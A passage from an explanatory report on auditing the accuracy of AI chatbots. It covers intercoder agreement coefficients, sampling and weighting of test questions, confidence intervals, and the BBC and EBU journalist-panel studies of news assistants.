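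Gwet's alternative, AC1, rests on the idea that coders guess only some of the time. When at least one coder guesses between two codes, he assumes, they agree half of the time. He then estimates how often guessing occurs from how evenly the coders used the codes, because random guesses would produce an even split. With π as the overall share of "error" codes, the estimate is 4π(1 − π), which is 1 when the codes split evenly and approaches 0 when one code dominates. Multiplying it by one half gives

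*p*<sub>e</sub> = 2π(1 − π)

In the example, π is 0.06 and *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.1128, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.1128) / (1 − 0.1128), or 0.91. For *q* codes, *p*<sub>e</sub> = Σπ<sub>k</sub>(1 − π<sub>k</sub>) / (*q* − 1).

| | 90 agreed correct, 2 agreed errors | 46 agreed correct, 46 agreed errors | Careful coder and idle coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% | 94% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
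| Fleiss' kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 | −0.03 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.29 | 0.84 | −0.03 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

The last column is the main reason to distrust AC1. The idle coder who marked everything correct without reading gets the highest score in the row. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, attribute such results to Gwet's correction, 2π(1 − π), which is the probability that two independent coders would disagree. In the example, Cohen's expected agreement and Gwet's correction add up to 1. Vach and Gerke also consider two raters who each rate 90% of cases positive. Their lowest possible agreement is 80%, which happens when they never agree on a negative. AC1 is then 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

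Gwet shows mathematically that AC1 is less biased than other agreement coefficients. Vach and Gerke reply that he measured bias as distance from a "true" value defined by his own model of guessing, so AC1 was bound to come closest.

AC1's supporters have a point that low kappas can make sound work look unreliable. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* examined diagnoses of personality disorders, and its raters agreed at least 88% of the time about schizoid personality disorder. It reports a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for one pair of raters, and argues that clinicians need confidence in their diagnoses. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators*, also give experimental evidence against kappa. They describe a 2022 experiment in which the researchers knew the right answers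 and could therefore calculate true reliability. Percent agreement explained 84% of the variation in true reliability, while kappa and alpha explained only 31%. AC1 did better than kappa and alpha but not as well as percent agreement.

However, the participants in that experiment judged the lengths of bars, and their mistakes were mostly failures of perception. Coders in an audit often disagree because they interpret a rule differently, so it is unclear how far the result applies to audits.

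For an accuracy audit, the low kappa in the first column seems the more useful warning. The coding is meant to find errors, and these two coders mostly found different ones. One of Gwet's own raters identified two people without the trait and the other identified five, with no overlap. AC1 gives credit for agreement on unremarkable cases, which are the majority and easy to code. Still, a kappa of 0.29 doesn't make the coding worthless. These codes support the limited claim that errors affect fewer than one response in five well enough.

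Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting two or more coefficients, chosen to suit the data. Printing the full table of codes would be better still, because readers could then calculate any coefficient they prefer and see where the coders disagreed.

### Thresholds

Krippendorff recommends relying on data only when alpha is at least 0.80, and accepting values from 0.667 to 0.80 for tentative conclusions. These limits date from his 1980 textbook on content analysis and dominate communication research. Medicine and many other fields use bands for kappa that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977.

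| Kappa | Landis and Koch's label |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| 0.01–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

The legal study's kappa of 0.77 is "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale but supports only tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard. NewsBench's coders reached an alpha of 0.39 on factual claims, which is "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale but too low for even tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard.

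Neither set of limits has much justification. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch admitted their bands were arbitrary, though they thought them a useful guide. Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, complain that researchers often rely on such rules of thumb without considering the context. Zhao and colleagues object more specifically that a fixed threshold favours studies of evenly divided subjects, because kappa and alpha are higher when codes split evenly. In an audit, the same coders using the same codebook could therefore pass when testing a bad assistant and fail when testing a good one.

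Switching coefficients doesn't solve this. In the worked example, swapping kappa for AC1 changes the coders' agreement from "fair" to "almost perfect". Vach and Gerke argue against applying Landis and Koch's labels to AC1, because the labels were never meant for it and AC1 values are usually higher than kappa values.

A more sensible test is whether the disagreements could change the audit's conclusion. In the example, the disagreements between the two coders leave the error rate somewhere between 2% and 10%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish the assistant from one that fails 45% of the time, but too wide to rank it against one that fails 7% of the time.

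### Double coding

To measure agreement, auditors have two or more people code the same responses without seeing each other's codes. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) audited whether a career-advice chatbot had followed its instructions, with 17,930 turns of conversation to code. Two coders first practised on 40 turns, compared results and revised the codebook. They then coded 200 new turns independently, and the team reported agreement separately for each of the twelve variables.

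Reporting agreement separately for each variable matters because an average can hide poor agreement on one of them. Agreement was excellent on whether the chatbot had asked an open question, with a kappa of 0.90, but kappa was only 0.34 on whether it had challenged the user. If an accuracy audit averaged its coefficients in the same way, near-perfect agreement about whether a response contained a link could hide poor agreement about whether its claims were true.

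Challenges were rare, so Nepal and colleagues also gave a kappa adjusted for prevalence. With two codes, this is twice the proportion of turns on which the coders agreed, minus one, so their figure of 0.86 means the coders agreed on 93% of turns. They reported that the chatbot challenged users in 1.2% of its turns, although it had instructions to challenge them gently. The coders disagreed on 7% of turns, which is several times that rate. The conclusion that challenges were rare is probably safe, but the exact figure is much less certain.

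The double-coded responses should be a random sample of the whole audit, because a hand-picked set or the first batch may be easier than the rest. The number of double-coded responses matters far more than their share of the total. Nepal and colleagues double-coded 200 turns, about 1% of their total, and the small percentage is not a problem if 200 turns are enough. By a standard large-sample formula, the 95% interval around the worked example's kappa of 0.29 runs from about −0.07 to 0.65, so 100 responses can't establish whether agreement was very poor or decent. With an even split, the interval around the kappa of 0.84 is narrower, from 0.73 to 0.95. The legal study's 48 responses give an interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.93.

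Rare codes therefore need much larger samples. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide for users of a text-coding program, suggests as a rule of thumb that the sample should be large enough to produce at least five chance agreements on each code. A code that coders use half of the time needs 20 responses. A code they use 6% of the time needs nearly 1,400, because they would agree on it by chance in only 0.36% of cases. Few audits are that large, so an auditor with a few hundred responses should probably double-code all of them. An auditor with thousands could oversample the responses that the first coder marked as errors, then weight the results back to their true proportions. Without the weighting, the extra errors would inflate kappa.

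Publishing an interval also shows how likely the coding is to miss a chosen standard. Hayes and Krippendorff calculate theirs by bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing random samples from the pairs of codes and recalculating alpha each time. In their newspaper example, alpha was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.81. True agreement had about a 1% chance of being below 0.70 and a 95% chance of being below 0.80. Audits often publish less, and the EBU and BBC's study gives no agreement coefficient.

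After the auditor has recorded the independent codes and calculated agreement, the two coders must settle their differences through discussion, or a third person must decide. This is called adjudication, and the published error rate should use its results. In the worked example, the resulting rate would be between 2% and 10%.

Agreement is evidence of reliability only if it is measured before the coders discuss their answers. Two people who talk until they agree will reach 100%, however bad the codebook is, and the junior one may have given in. Readers need to know what would happen if another pair of coders repeated the work, and agreement between coders working independently is an estimate of that. For the same reason, the 40 practice turns could not count towards Nepal and colleagues' result.

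### Why coders disagree

A low coefficient doesn't show why coders disagreed, and the remedy for one cause can be useless for another. Careless coders misread responses, skip links or lose concentration late in the day. Their mistakes tend to be scattered across the codebook, and they often contradict themselves when they unknowingly code the same response twice. Shorter sessions and better training help.

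When the rules are vague, two coders may disagree even if each is consistent. The disagreements then cluster around particular codes. Nepal and colleagues' coders had trouble coding challenges because they had to decide whether a doubt came from the chatbot or from something the user had said earlier. The remedy, as in a pilot, is to rewrite the rule and try it on fresh responses.

Some responses remain ambiguous under any reasonable rule. RTVE's evaluator thought it mattered that ChatGPT had written "experience" where the source suggested "preparation". Another competent journalist could apply the same rule to the same two sentences and decide that the difference did not matter. More training might make the coders agree, but only by teaching them an arbitrary convention. Reporting the number of disputed responses and the error rate under each reading is more honest.

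*Where the Evidence Lives* (Ikeda and Ishikawa, 2026) shows how far such disagreements can change a result. Ikeda and Ishikawa audited Lita, an AI companion they had built and run for about a month with nine colleagues. AI companions are chatbots that stay in contact with users and often describe themselves as remembering or being changed by them. Lita wrote notes about how it was changing, and was supposed to merge a new note with an old one if they overlapped. It never did, because the software compared notes by splitting them at spaces, and the notes were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words.

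Ikeda and Ishikawa wanted to know how many of Lita's 184 notes a working version would have merged. They had a language model judge whether pairs of notes were redundant, which gave an estimate of 25.5%. To check the model's judgments, two team members independently coded 100 pairs, using the same wording the model had received.

The two coders agreed on 58 of the 100 pairs, and kappa was 0.02. Coder A marked 36 pairs as redundant and coder B marked 24, but only nine pairs were marked by both. Picking pairs at random would have produced an expected overlap of between eight and nine. The coders therefore differed in which pairs they considered redundant, not just in how readily they marked them.

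The researchers then corrected the model's estimate for its errors, using different versions of the human codes as the standard.

| Standard for correcting the model | Estimated share of notes merged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 25.5% | – |
| Only pairs on which the coders agreed | 37.5% | 22.0–55.7% |
| Coder A | 63.0% | 53.3–69.0% |
| Coder B | 52.2% | 39.1–60.9% |

If the team had used only coder A, they could have reported that a working Lita would have merged 63% of its notes, with an interval that looked sound but excluded both coder B's estimate and the model's. An interval calculated from one person's codes accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that someone else would have coded differently.

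Using only the agreed pairs doesn't solve the problem either, because it discards the 42 that the coders found hardest. Among the agreed pairs, 4.9% of those the model had rejected were redundant. Across all 100 pairs, coder A judged 25% of the rejected ones redundant. Auditors who test an automated judge only on cases where people agree will similarly tend to overestimate how well it handles cases where they disagree.

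It isn't clear whether the rule or the notes caused the low agreement. Coders had to decide whether, given one note, there was any point in storing the other, which left a lot to their judgment. But agreement was little better on a stricter question, whether both notes recorded the same specific realization, with a kappa of 0.08. Ikeda and Ishikawa did not test other instructions, so it is unknown whether better ones would have helped.

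### Agreement and correctness

Coders can agree completely and still be wrong. In the footbridge example, two coders who relied on the council's 2024 estimate would both accept the wrong cost, and this would not lower their kappa. Coders who share a newsroom, a language or a favourite reference site are especially likely to make the same mistakes, and a codebook that requires a bad source will lead all of them to the same errors.

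In *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff distinguishes replicability, which agreement between coders measures, from accuracy, which means matching a trusted standard. Accuracy is the stronger evidence, but a trusted standard rarely exists, and if one covered every response there would be no need for coders. Checking accuracy can still be practical for a small sample. An auditor could mix 20 responses containing known errors into the pile and see how many the coders catch, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. A subject specialist could also recheck some of the responses that both coders passed as correct, since those never go to adjudication.

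Including a specialist among the coders may well lower the agreement figure. If two generalists both overlook a misquoted statute, they will agree, but a lawyer who replaces one of them will catch the error and disagree with the other.

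## Choosing questions and repeating them

Even if every answer is coded correctly, an audit measures the error rate only for the questions it includes. To generalize beyond them, an auditor has to draw the questions from a sampling frame, a list or stream that stands in for a larger population. Every frame available to outsiders leaves out much of what people ask.

### Where the questions come from

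The companies' own records would be the best source to sample questions from. OpenAI and Harvard researchers used them to study about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* puts the share that sought information at 24%, up from 14% a year earlier. Practical guidance, such as tutoring or a workout plan, made up about 29%, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. The study covered only consumer plans, and no human read the messages. Auditors can use it to decide what proportion of each type of question to aim for, but it doesn't supply any questions.

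Public chat logs are the nearest substitute. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sorted more than 1.8 million queries from four collections. WildChat contains conversations from people who agreed to be recorded in return for free access to ChatGPT. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where visitors compare chatbots, and ShareGPT from a browser extension for sharing conversations. For the fourth and smallest collection, about 1,000 survey participants donated up to ten prompts each.

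The mix of prompts depends heavily on the source. Requests for information made up 74% of the donated prompts but only 42% of those from the comparison website. In WildChat, 56% of queries asked for writing or other content. Donors may have held back embarrassing prompts, and visitors to a comparison site may be trying to make the chatbots fail. *compar:IA* (2026) analyzes more than 175,000 conversations from a French government comparison site and acknowledges a similar possible bias in which prompts people chose to enter. It also notes that most health prompts asked for advice.

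Ceron and colleagues count requests for advice as information-seeking, whereas OpenAI classifies many of them as practical guidance. This difference probably explains part of the gap between OpenAI's 24% and the average of 40% across the four collections.

Other frames start from documents or from experts instead of users.

| Sampling frame | Useful for | Over-represents |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs | Finding what large numbers of people look up | Short keyword phrases and attempts to reach a particular website |
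| Public chat logs | Real wording, including vague and badly typed prompts | Volunteers, enthusiasts and people testing chatbots |
| Donated conversations | Linking questions to a known group of people | Prompts that donors are happy to show |
| Questions written from news stories | Testing new facts with a dated source | Details that journalists reported but few readers would ask about |
| Expert-written hard cases | Finding weaknesses | Traps and disputed points |

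In the multiple-choice study of same-day news, the source articles strongly shaped the questions. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* explains that the questions asked for exact figures, named sources, locations and times from BBC articles. Such details are easy to mark, but a reader who wants to know what happened in Ankara yesterday is unlikely to ask for them. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) uses the same approach on a much larger scale, with 22,000 pairs of questions and answers that software generated from the British government's website. These cover a wide range of public services, though probably in the government's vocabulary more often than the public's.

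Fact-checkers can draw on an unusual source of test questions, the claims they are about to debunk. From February 2026, Full Fact put such claims to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models, using a neutral question that a reader might reasonably ask. It recorded 39 major errors in five months, many of them about fake or miscaptioned images. Wrong answers in these cases can do real damage. But an error rate can't be calculated without the number of questions, and few people ask mostly about fakes.

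Ceron and colleagues' results also show that an audit with an answer key can't cover many of the questions people ask. They classed about 60% of information-seeking queries as analytical, meaning that the answer needs comparison, judgment or advice. A coder can check the answer to "Foods high in protein" against a source, but not the answer to "How do I establish boundaries?", although a response to that question may still contain false claims.

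### Stratifying and weighting

A random sample of real questions would contain very few on some important subjects. Ceron and colleagues found that 9.1% of the information-seeking queries they analysed were about health and around 2.3% were about politics. In a random sample of 300 such queries, an auditor could expect about seven on politics, too few to judge an assistant's accuracy on the subject.

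Auditors can avoid this by stratifying, which means dividing the frame into groups, drawing a set number of questions from each, and weighting the results to match actual use. Suppose an auditor draws 100 questions from each of three groups and gets the following hypothetical results.

| Topic | Share of real queries | Questions in audit | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 9.1% | 100 | 12 |
| Politics | 2.3% | 100 | 30 |
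| Everything else | 88.6% | 100 | 6 |

The assistant got 48 of 300 questions wrong, or 16%. To estimate how often users would get a wrong answer, the auditor multiplies each group's error rate by its share of real queries and adds the results: 0.091 × 12% + 0.023 × 30% + 0.886 × 6%, or about 7%. The 16% is correct for this set of questions, but only the 7% describes ordinary use, provided the shares are right.

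Stratifying makes the overall estimate less precise but gives the auditor a usable result on politics. The weighted rate depends mostly on the 100 questions in the last group, so its standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the rate that an unlimited number of questions would give) is about 2.1 percentage points. A random sample of 300 with the same error rate would have a standard error of 1.5 points.

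The same method works for languages. The same-day news study asked 25 questions a day from each of six BBC regional services, including Hindi, Arabic and Turkish. Equal numbers make languages easy to compare, but a plain average then gives every service the same weight, regardless of how many people use assistants in its language. Ceron and colleagues removed most queries in other languages before their analysis, so their topic shares are a poor guide to what people ask in Hindi.

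Stratifying by risk needs more thought, because the strata could reasonably be weighted by harm instead of frequency. A wrong answer about mixing medicines could matter more than a hundred wrong release dates. To weight by harm, the auditor would have to put a number on that difference, and readers could fairly dispute the number. Publishing results for high-risk questions separately avoids this problem.

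The weights are uncertain. Ceron and colleagues' classifiers made some errors, scoring 0.81 to 0.83 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Their logs also date from 2023 to 2025, and use has changed since. An auditor could calculate the overall rate with two or three plausible sets of weights. A change from 7% to 8% would hardly matter, but the auditor should tell readers about a large change, such as from 7% to 20%.

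### Intervals around an error rate

If an assistant gets 10 of 30 questions wrong, its observed error rate is 33%. Another 30 questions from the same frame could easily have produced seven errors or thirteen. The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that are compatible with the result. For an observed rate *p* from *n* questions, its limits are

(*p* + *z*<sup>2</sup>/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*<sup>2</sup>/4*n*<sup>2</sup>)) / (1 + *z*<sup>2</sup>/*n*)

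where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 10 errors in 30 questions, the interval runs from about 19% to 51%. The assistant might fail on one question in five or on half of them. With 100 errors in 300 questions, the observed rate is the same but the interval narrows to between 28% and 39%. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many questions.

Many textbooks teach a simpler interval, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which works badly when errors are rare. If an assistant makes no errors in 30 questions, this interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 30 questions can't prove that the assistant never fails. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 11%.

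Neither formula can correct for a bad frame. A million prompts from WildChat would produce a very narrow interval that described only WildChat's volunteers.

### More questions or more repeats

According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing test results, one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Repeating each question helps less than most people expect.

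Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variation in a score into two parts. Some questions are harder than others, and the answers to any one question vary between attempts. If an auditor asks *n* questions *K* times each,

standard error = √((*V*<sub>q</sub> + *V*<sub>r</sub>/*K*) / *n*)

Here *V*<sub>q</sub> is the variance between questions and *V*<sub>r</sub> is the average variance between repeats of one question. Suppose they are 0.15 and 0.10, which would fit an assistant that is wrong about half the time.

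| Design | Responses to mark | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 questions, asked once | 30 | 9.1 points |
| 30 questions, asked ten times | 300 | 7.3 points |
| 300 questions, asked once | 300 | 2.9 points |

Asking 30 questions ten times takes as much marking as asking 300 questions once, but gives a standard error two and a half times as large. Repeats reduce only the *V*<sub>r</sub> part. However many times the auditor repeated the same 30 questions, the standard error would never fall below 7.1 points, because those questions might be unusually hard or easy.

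An auditor who treated the 300 repeated responses as 300 independent questions would report a standard error of 2.9 points instead of 7.3. Mistakes of about this size seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical tests of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

Repeating questions is still worthwhile when good ones are scarce, for instance because a specialist needs a day to establish each answer. It is also the only way to measure consistency. An assistant with a 50% error rate might always fail on the same half of the questions, or it might fail half of the time on every question. One run can't distinguish these cases, but the difference matters to a user who is thinking of asking again.

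Auditors who use an API can often make answers steadier by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right ranges evenly from one in three on the hardest to certain on the easiest. Its average score is 67%. At a temperature of zero, it always gives its likelier answer, so it gets right only the questions where its chance was above one half. The average rises to 75% and no longer reflects the product people use. The variance between questions, which repeating questions can't reduce, also grows about fivefold.

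### Related questions and paired comparisons

Questions can also be related. If an audit asks five questions about one news story and the assistant's search tool misses that story, the assistant may get all five wrong. The auditor then has something closer to one piece of evidence than five. Statisticians call a group of related questions a cluster.

Miller recalculated the standard errors for three established tests. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, and allowing for the shared passages roughly tripled its standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. The standard error nearly doubled for a test of 250 mathematics problems translated into ten languages, but rose by only 10% for a set of school reading-comprehension questions. Because the effect varies so much, an auditor has to calculate the effect from the results.

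A standard approximation for planning an audit is that clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of questions per cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. If an auditor writes five questions on each of 60 stories and ρ is 0.3, the multiplier is 2.2, so the 300 questions give as much information as about 136 independent ones. One question on each of 136 stories would give the same information with fewer answers to mark. Rewordings and translations of one question also form a cluster.

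An audit can measure the difference between two assistants much more precisely than it measures either one's error rate, provided that both answer the same questions. Suppose that in an audit of 300 questions, assistant A gets 60 wrong (20%) and assistant B gets 78 wrong (26%). If the auditor treats the two results as separate samples, the 95% interval for the six-point gap runs from about −1 to 13 points, so A might not be better.

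But suppose both assistants failed on the same 50 questions, while A alone failed on another 10 and B alone on another 28. The 50 questions both failed and the 212 both got right don't show which assistant is better. Comparing the assistants question by question removes this shared variation. The interval for the gap then runs from about 2 to 10 points, which is decent evidence that A is better on questions of this kind. The interval is narrower because the two assistants find the same questions hard, which Miller expects even of unrelated models.

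A paired audit has to put each question to every assistant at about the same time, since a correct answer can change overnight. The auditor also has to keep the results for each question, because overall percentages aren't enough to calculate the paired interval. Small gaps still take many questions to detect. With the same level of overlap, an auditor would need about 1,100 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap.

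### Full Fact's benchmark

After its trial with debunked claims, Full Fact began its ten-week benchmark of 22 daily questions, and it published the first results in autumn 2026. Fact-checkers and data scientists marked the answers by hand against the five criteria in Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*:

- Factuality covers whether claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
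- Transparency covers whether the chatbot cites good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.
- Timeliness covers whether information is current, and whether the chatbot recognizes that what it knows may be out of date.
- Consistency covers whether it gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings.
- Civic responsibility covers whether answers on democratic questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation.

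Of these criteria, only factuality and timeliness overlap much. A chatbot that gives an old benefit rate as current fails on both. Only the consistency criterion justifies ten weeks of work.

Full Fact found that none of the chatbots repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. But they sometimes presented old information as current or didn't account for a change in a policy or figure. Full Fact points out that these errors matter most when they concern someone's rights or entitlements.

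Several chatbots also treated the United Kingdom as if it had one set of rules, and tended to give a single broad answer without saying where it applied. England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland differ on many public services, so an answer that is right in Leeds can be wrong in Glasgow. Coders who worked only from an English source could easily miss the problem.

Chatbots also varied in how clearly they attributed claims to sources. In one of the few clear failures of consistency, a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

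These findings are good evidence that particular failures happen and recur, but much weaker evidence of how often chatbots are wrong in general. With the same illustrative variances as before, asking 22 questions once would give a standard error of 10.7 points, and asking them every day for ten weeks would reduce it only to 8.3. The benchmark could detect that one chatbot had started to fail on voter ID questions, but it could not reliably rank chatbots whose overall error rates differed by a few points.

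Because the questions are public, developers could fix those 22 answers without improving anything else. Full Fact plans further reports over the next year, and it could repeat some of the questions to track change and add new ones that no developer has seen.

Repeats are also difficult because an audit can change the answers it measures, as the earlier trial shows. Full Fact asked its questions again after publishing each fact check. All the models that had accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window then answered correctly, and in several other cases models cited Full Fact's own article. Grok's new answer withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but wrongly stated that he was not mayor. Google later retested the claims on the Gemini website and said that Gemini consistently debunked them. But Google tested a different version of the product,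 and the fact checks were already online, so its result doesn't show what users would have seen on the first day.

### What fixed prompts miss

All of these designs send the assistant a finished question. Real users decide what to mention, misunderstand replies and stop when they think they have an answer. In an Oxford-led experiment, Andrew Bean and colleagues tested how much this matters. They released the study as a preprint in 2025 and published it in a journal in 2026.

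Researchers gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios from a set of ten. Each participant had to identify conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, with options ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use.

| | Model alone | People using a model |
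|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either task. Some participants omitted symptoms that the model needed. Models also suggested relevant conditions that participants left out of their final answers. An audit that gave the models each full scenario would have correctly found that they nearly always named a relevant condition, but that finding would have been badly misleading about how much the models helped people.

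The three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Ten scenarios are also few, however many people attempt them, so the exact percentages may not hold for other illnesses. But the gap in naming conditions is about 60 points on the same scenarios, so different scenarios would be unlikely to remove it.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) found a similar but smaller effect with exam questions. Paid participants answered 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with the help of GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model. They could see the full question and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. When the models worked alone and could answer freely, GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points on average. When people used them, the gap fell to nine points, or five if people had first tried the question themselves.

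Two opposing effects seem to explain this. Users left out parts of the questions, which made them more ambiguous and lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on mathematics, where it had done so well with the full text. Users also caught some of the models' mistakes, which helped Llama more because it made more of them. A ranking based on fixed prompts can therefore exaggerate how much a user would gain by switching assistants.

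How auditors ask fixed questions somewhat affects how closely models' scores match those of people using them. When Chang and colleagues required the models to reply with a single letter, the two sets of scores differed by an average of 21 points. Letting the models answer in their own words cut this to 10 points. But even then, the questions that were hard for models alone were often not the ones that were hard for people with a model's help. The correlation in difficulty was about 0.45, whereas random variation alone would have left it at 0.88 or higher.

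Recruiting people for every audit would be slow and expensive, so some researchers use a language model to play the user. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients did not predict how real participants would fail. Chang and colleagues had more success after training their simulator on real conversations from the study, which raised its correlation with real users' accuracy by 22 to 26 points on questions left out of its training. Auditors using simulated users would still need some real ones to train the simulator and to check that it makes the same mistakes.

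## Expert panels: the BBC and EBU studies

Most questions about the news have no answer key. There are many acceptable ways to explain why Justin Trudeau resigned, so someone who knows the story has to judge whether an assistant's explanation would mislead. The BBC therefore had its journalists grade assistants' responses in a study published in February 2025. That October, it published a much larger study with the EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters.

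### The BBC's first study

In December 2024 the BBC put 100 news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking them to use BBC News sources where possible. The BBC normally blocks AI companies from its websites but lifted the block for the study. Journalists who specialized in each subject then marked the responses. They found significant issues in 51% of responses and at least some issues in about nine out of ten (Tobitt, 2025, *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*). Gemini had the highest rate of significant issues, at over 60%, and Perplexity the lowest, at just over 40%. In one response, Gemini wrongly said that the National Health Service recommends that smokers quit by methods other than vaping.

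Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) reports that 19% of the responses that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, and that 13% of quotes attributed to BBC articles were altered or missing from the article. The 13% figure is based on very little data. According to Tobitt, the BBC found eight bad quotes, and 62 responses contained BBC quotes. Treating that as 8 out of 62 gives a 95% interval from about 7% to 23%.

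The BBC also called for a regulator or research institute to evaluate assistants regularly. Broadcasters ran the next evaluation too, this time with 22 taking part.

### How the second study worked

The broadcasters came from 18 countries and worked in 14 languages. They used the same 30 core questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The project team started from popular searches by BBC audiences, added data from the EBU, and kept the questions that the most broadcasters had covered. It did not consider difficulty or try to trick the assistants.

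Four broadcasters asked the questions in English and the others translated them. Finland's Yle ran the test in both Finnish and Swedish, bringing the total to 23 sets of 30 questions. With four assistants, that made 2,760 possible responses. Refusals, technical failures and journalists' absences reduced the number to 2,709. Some broadcasters also added questions on local stories, but the main results exclude these.

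Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster entered its questions into the free versions of the assistants, starting a new chat for each question. Each prompt began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Like the BBC, many of the broadcasters block AI companies, and they also lifted their blocks until they had collected the responses.

The 271 journalists each reviewed about 11 responses without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorializing and context, and answered an additional question about direct quotes. For each, they chose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if, given the facts on the day of the response, it could materially mislead the reader. The journalists received written and video briefings with examples of issues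 that were and weren't significant, and had to describe any significant issue they found.

For each significant issue, the broadcaster's project team then checked whether the journalist had clear evidence and had put the issue in the right category. A central team made a further check.

### What the journalists found

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of responses. The EBU and BBC publish the counts for each assistant in an appendix, and these counts support a different assessment of Gemini than the headline results do.

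| Responses with a significant issue | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% | 31% |
| General accuracy | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| Direct quotes (only responses with quotes) | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% | 12% |
| Context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% | 14% |

Gemini was by far the worst assistant overall, but it had the lowest rate of significant issues on the general accuracy question, at 14% (94 of 675 responses). ChatGPT's rate was 20% (135 of 678). Someone who relied on the overall ranking to choose the most factually accurate assistant could easily have chosen badly.

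Gemini's lead on general accuracy doesn't make it the most accurate of the four, because it misquoted people more often. When the study combines general accuracy with quotes, every assistant has significant problems in between 18% and 22% of responses, and the overall rate is 20%. Gemini's lead on general accuracy also disappears if minor inaccuracies count. Journalists found at least a minor inaccuracy in 50% of Gemini's responses, 51% of ChatGPT's and about 45% of the other two assistants'. Gemini also often gave no links, which made its claims harder to check, so journalists may have missed more of its errors.

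Sourcing explains most of Gemini's overall result. In 42% of its responses it gave no link to a specific page, which the study counted as a significant issue even if every claim was true. In 54% it credited a source wrongly or in a way that nobody could verify. For example, it attributed an explanation of the Los Angeles fires to CBC News, then gave five links, none of them to CBC. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of responses. Without Gemini, the headline figure of 45% would have been about 34%.

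Copilot's weakness was context. Sweden's SVT thought this was probably because Copilot gave the shortest answers, which left no room to explain complex subjects. Longer answers have more room for factual mistakes, so an assistant can get lower ratings for either short or long answers.

Many of the factual errors came from old information. In late May, about five weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that he was still pope. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same response. It also told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing an article from 2006.

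### Whether the assistants improved

The 51% from the first study and the 45% from the second aren't comparable, because the second study adds 21 other broadcasters. The EBU and BBC instead compare the BBC's results from each study, and they include the BBC's local questions in the second to enlarge the sample.

| BBC responses with a significant issue | First round (362 responses) | Second round (237 responses) |
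|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

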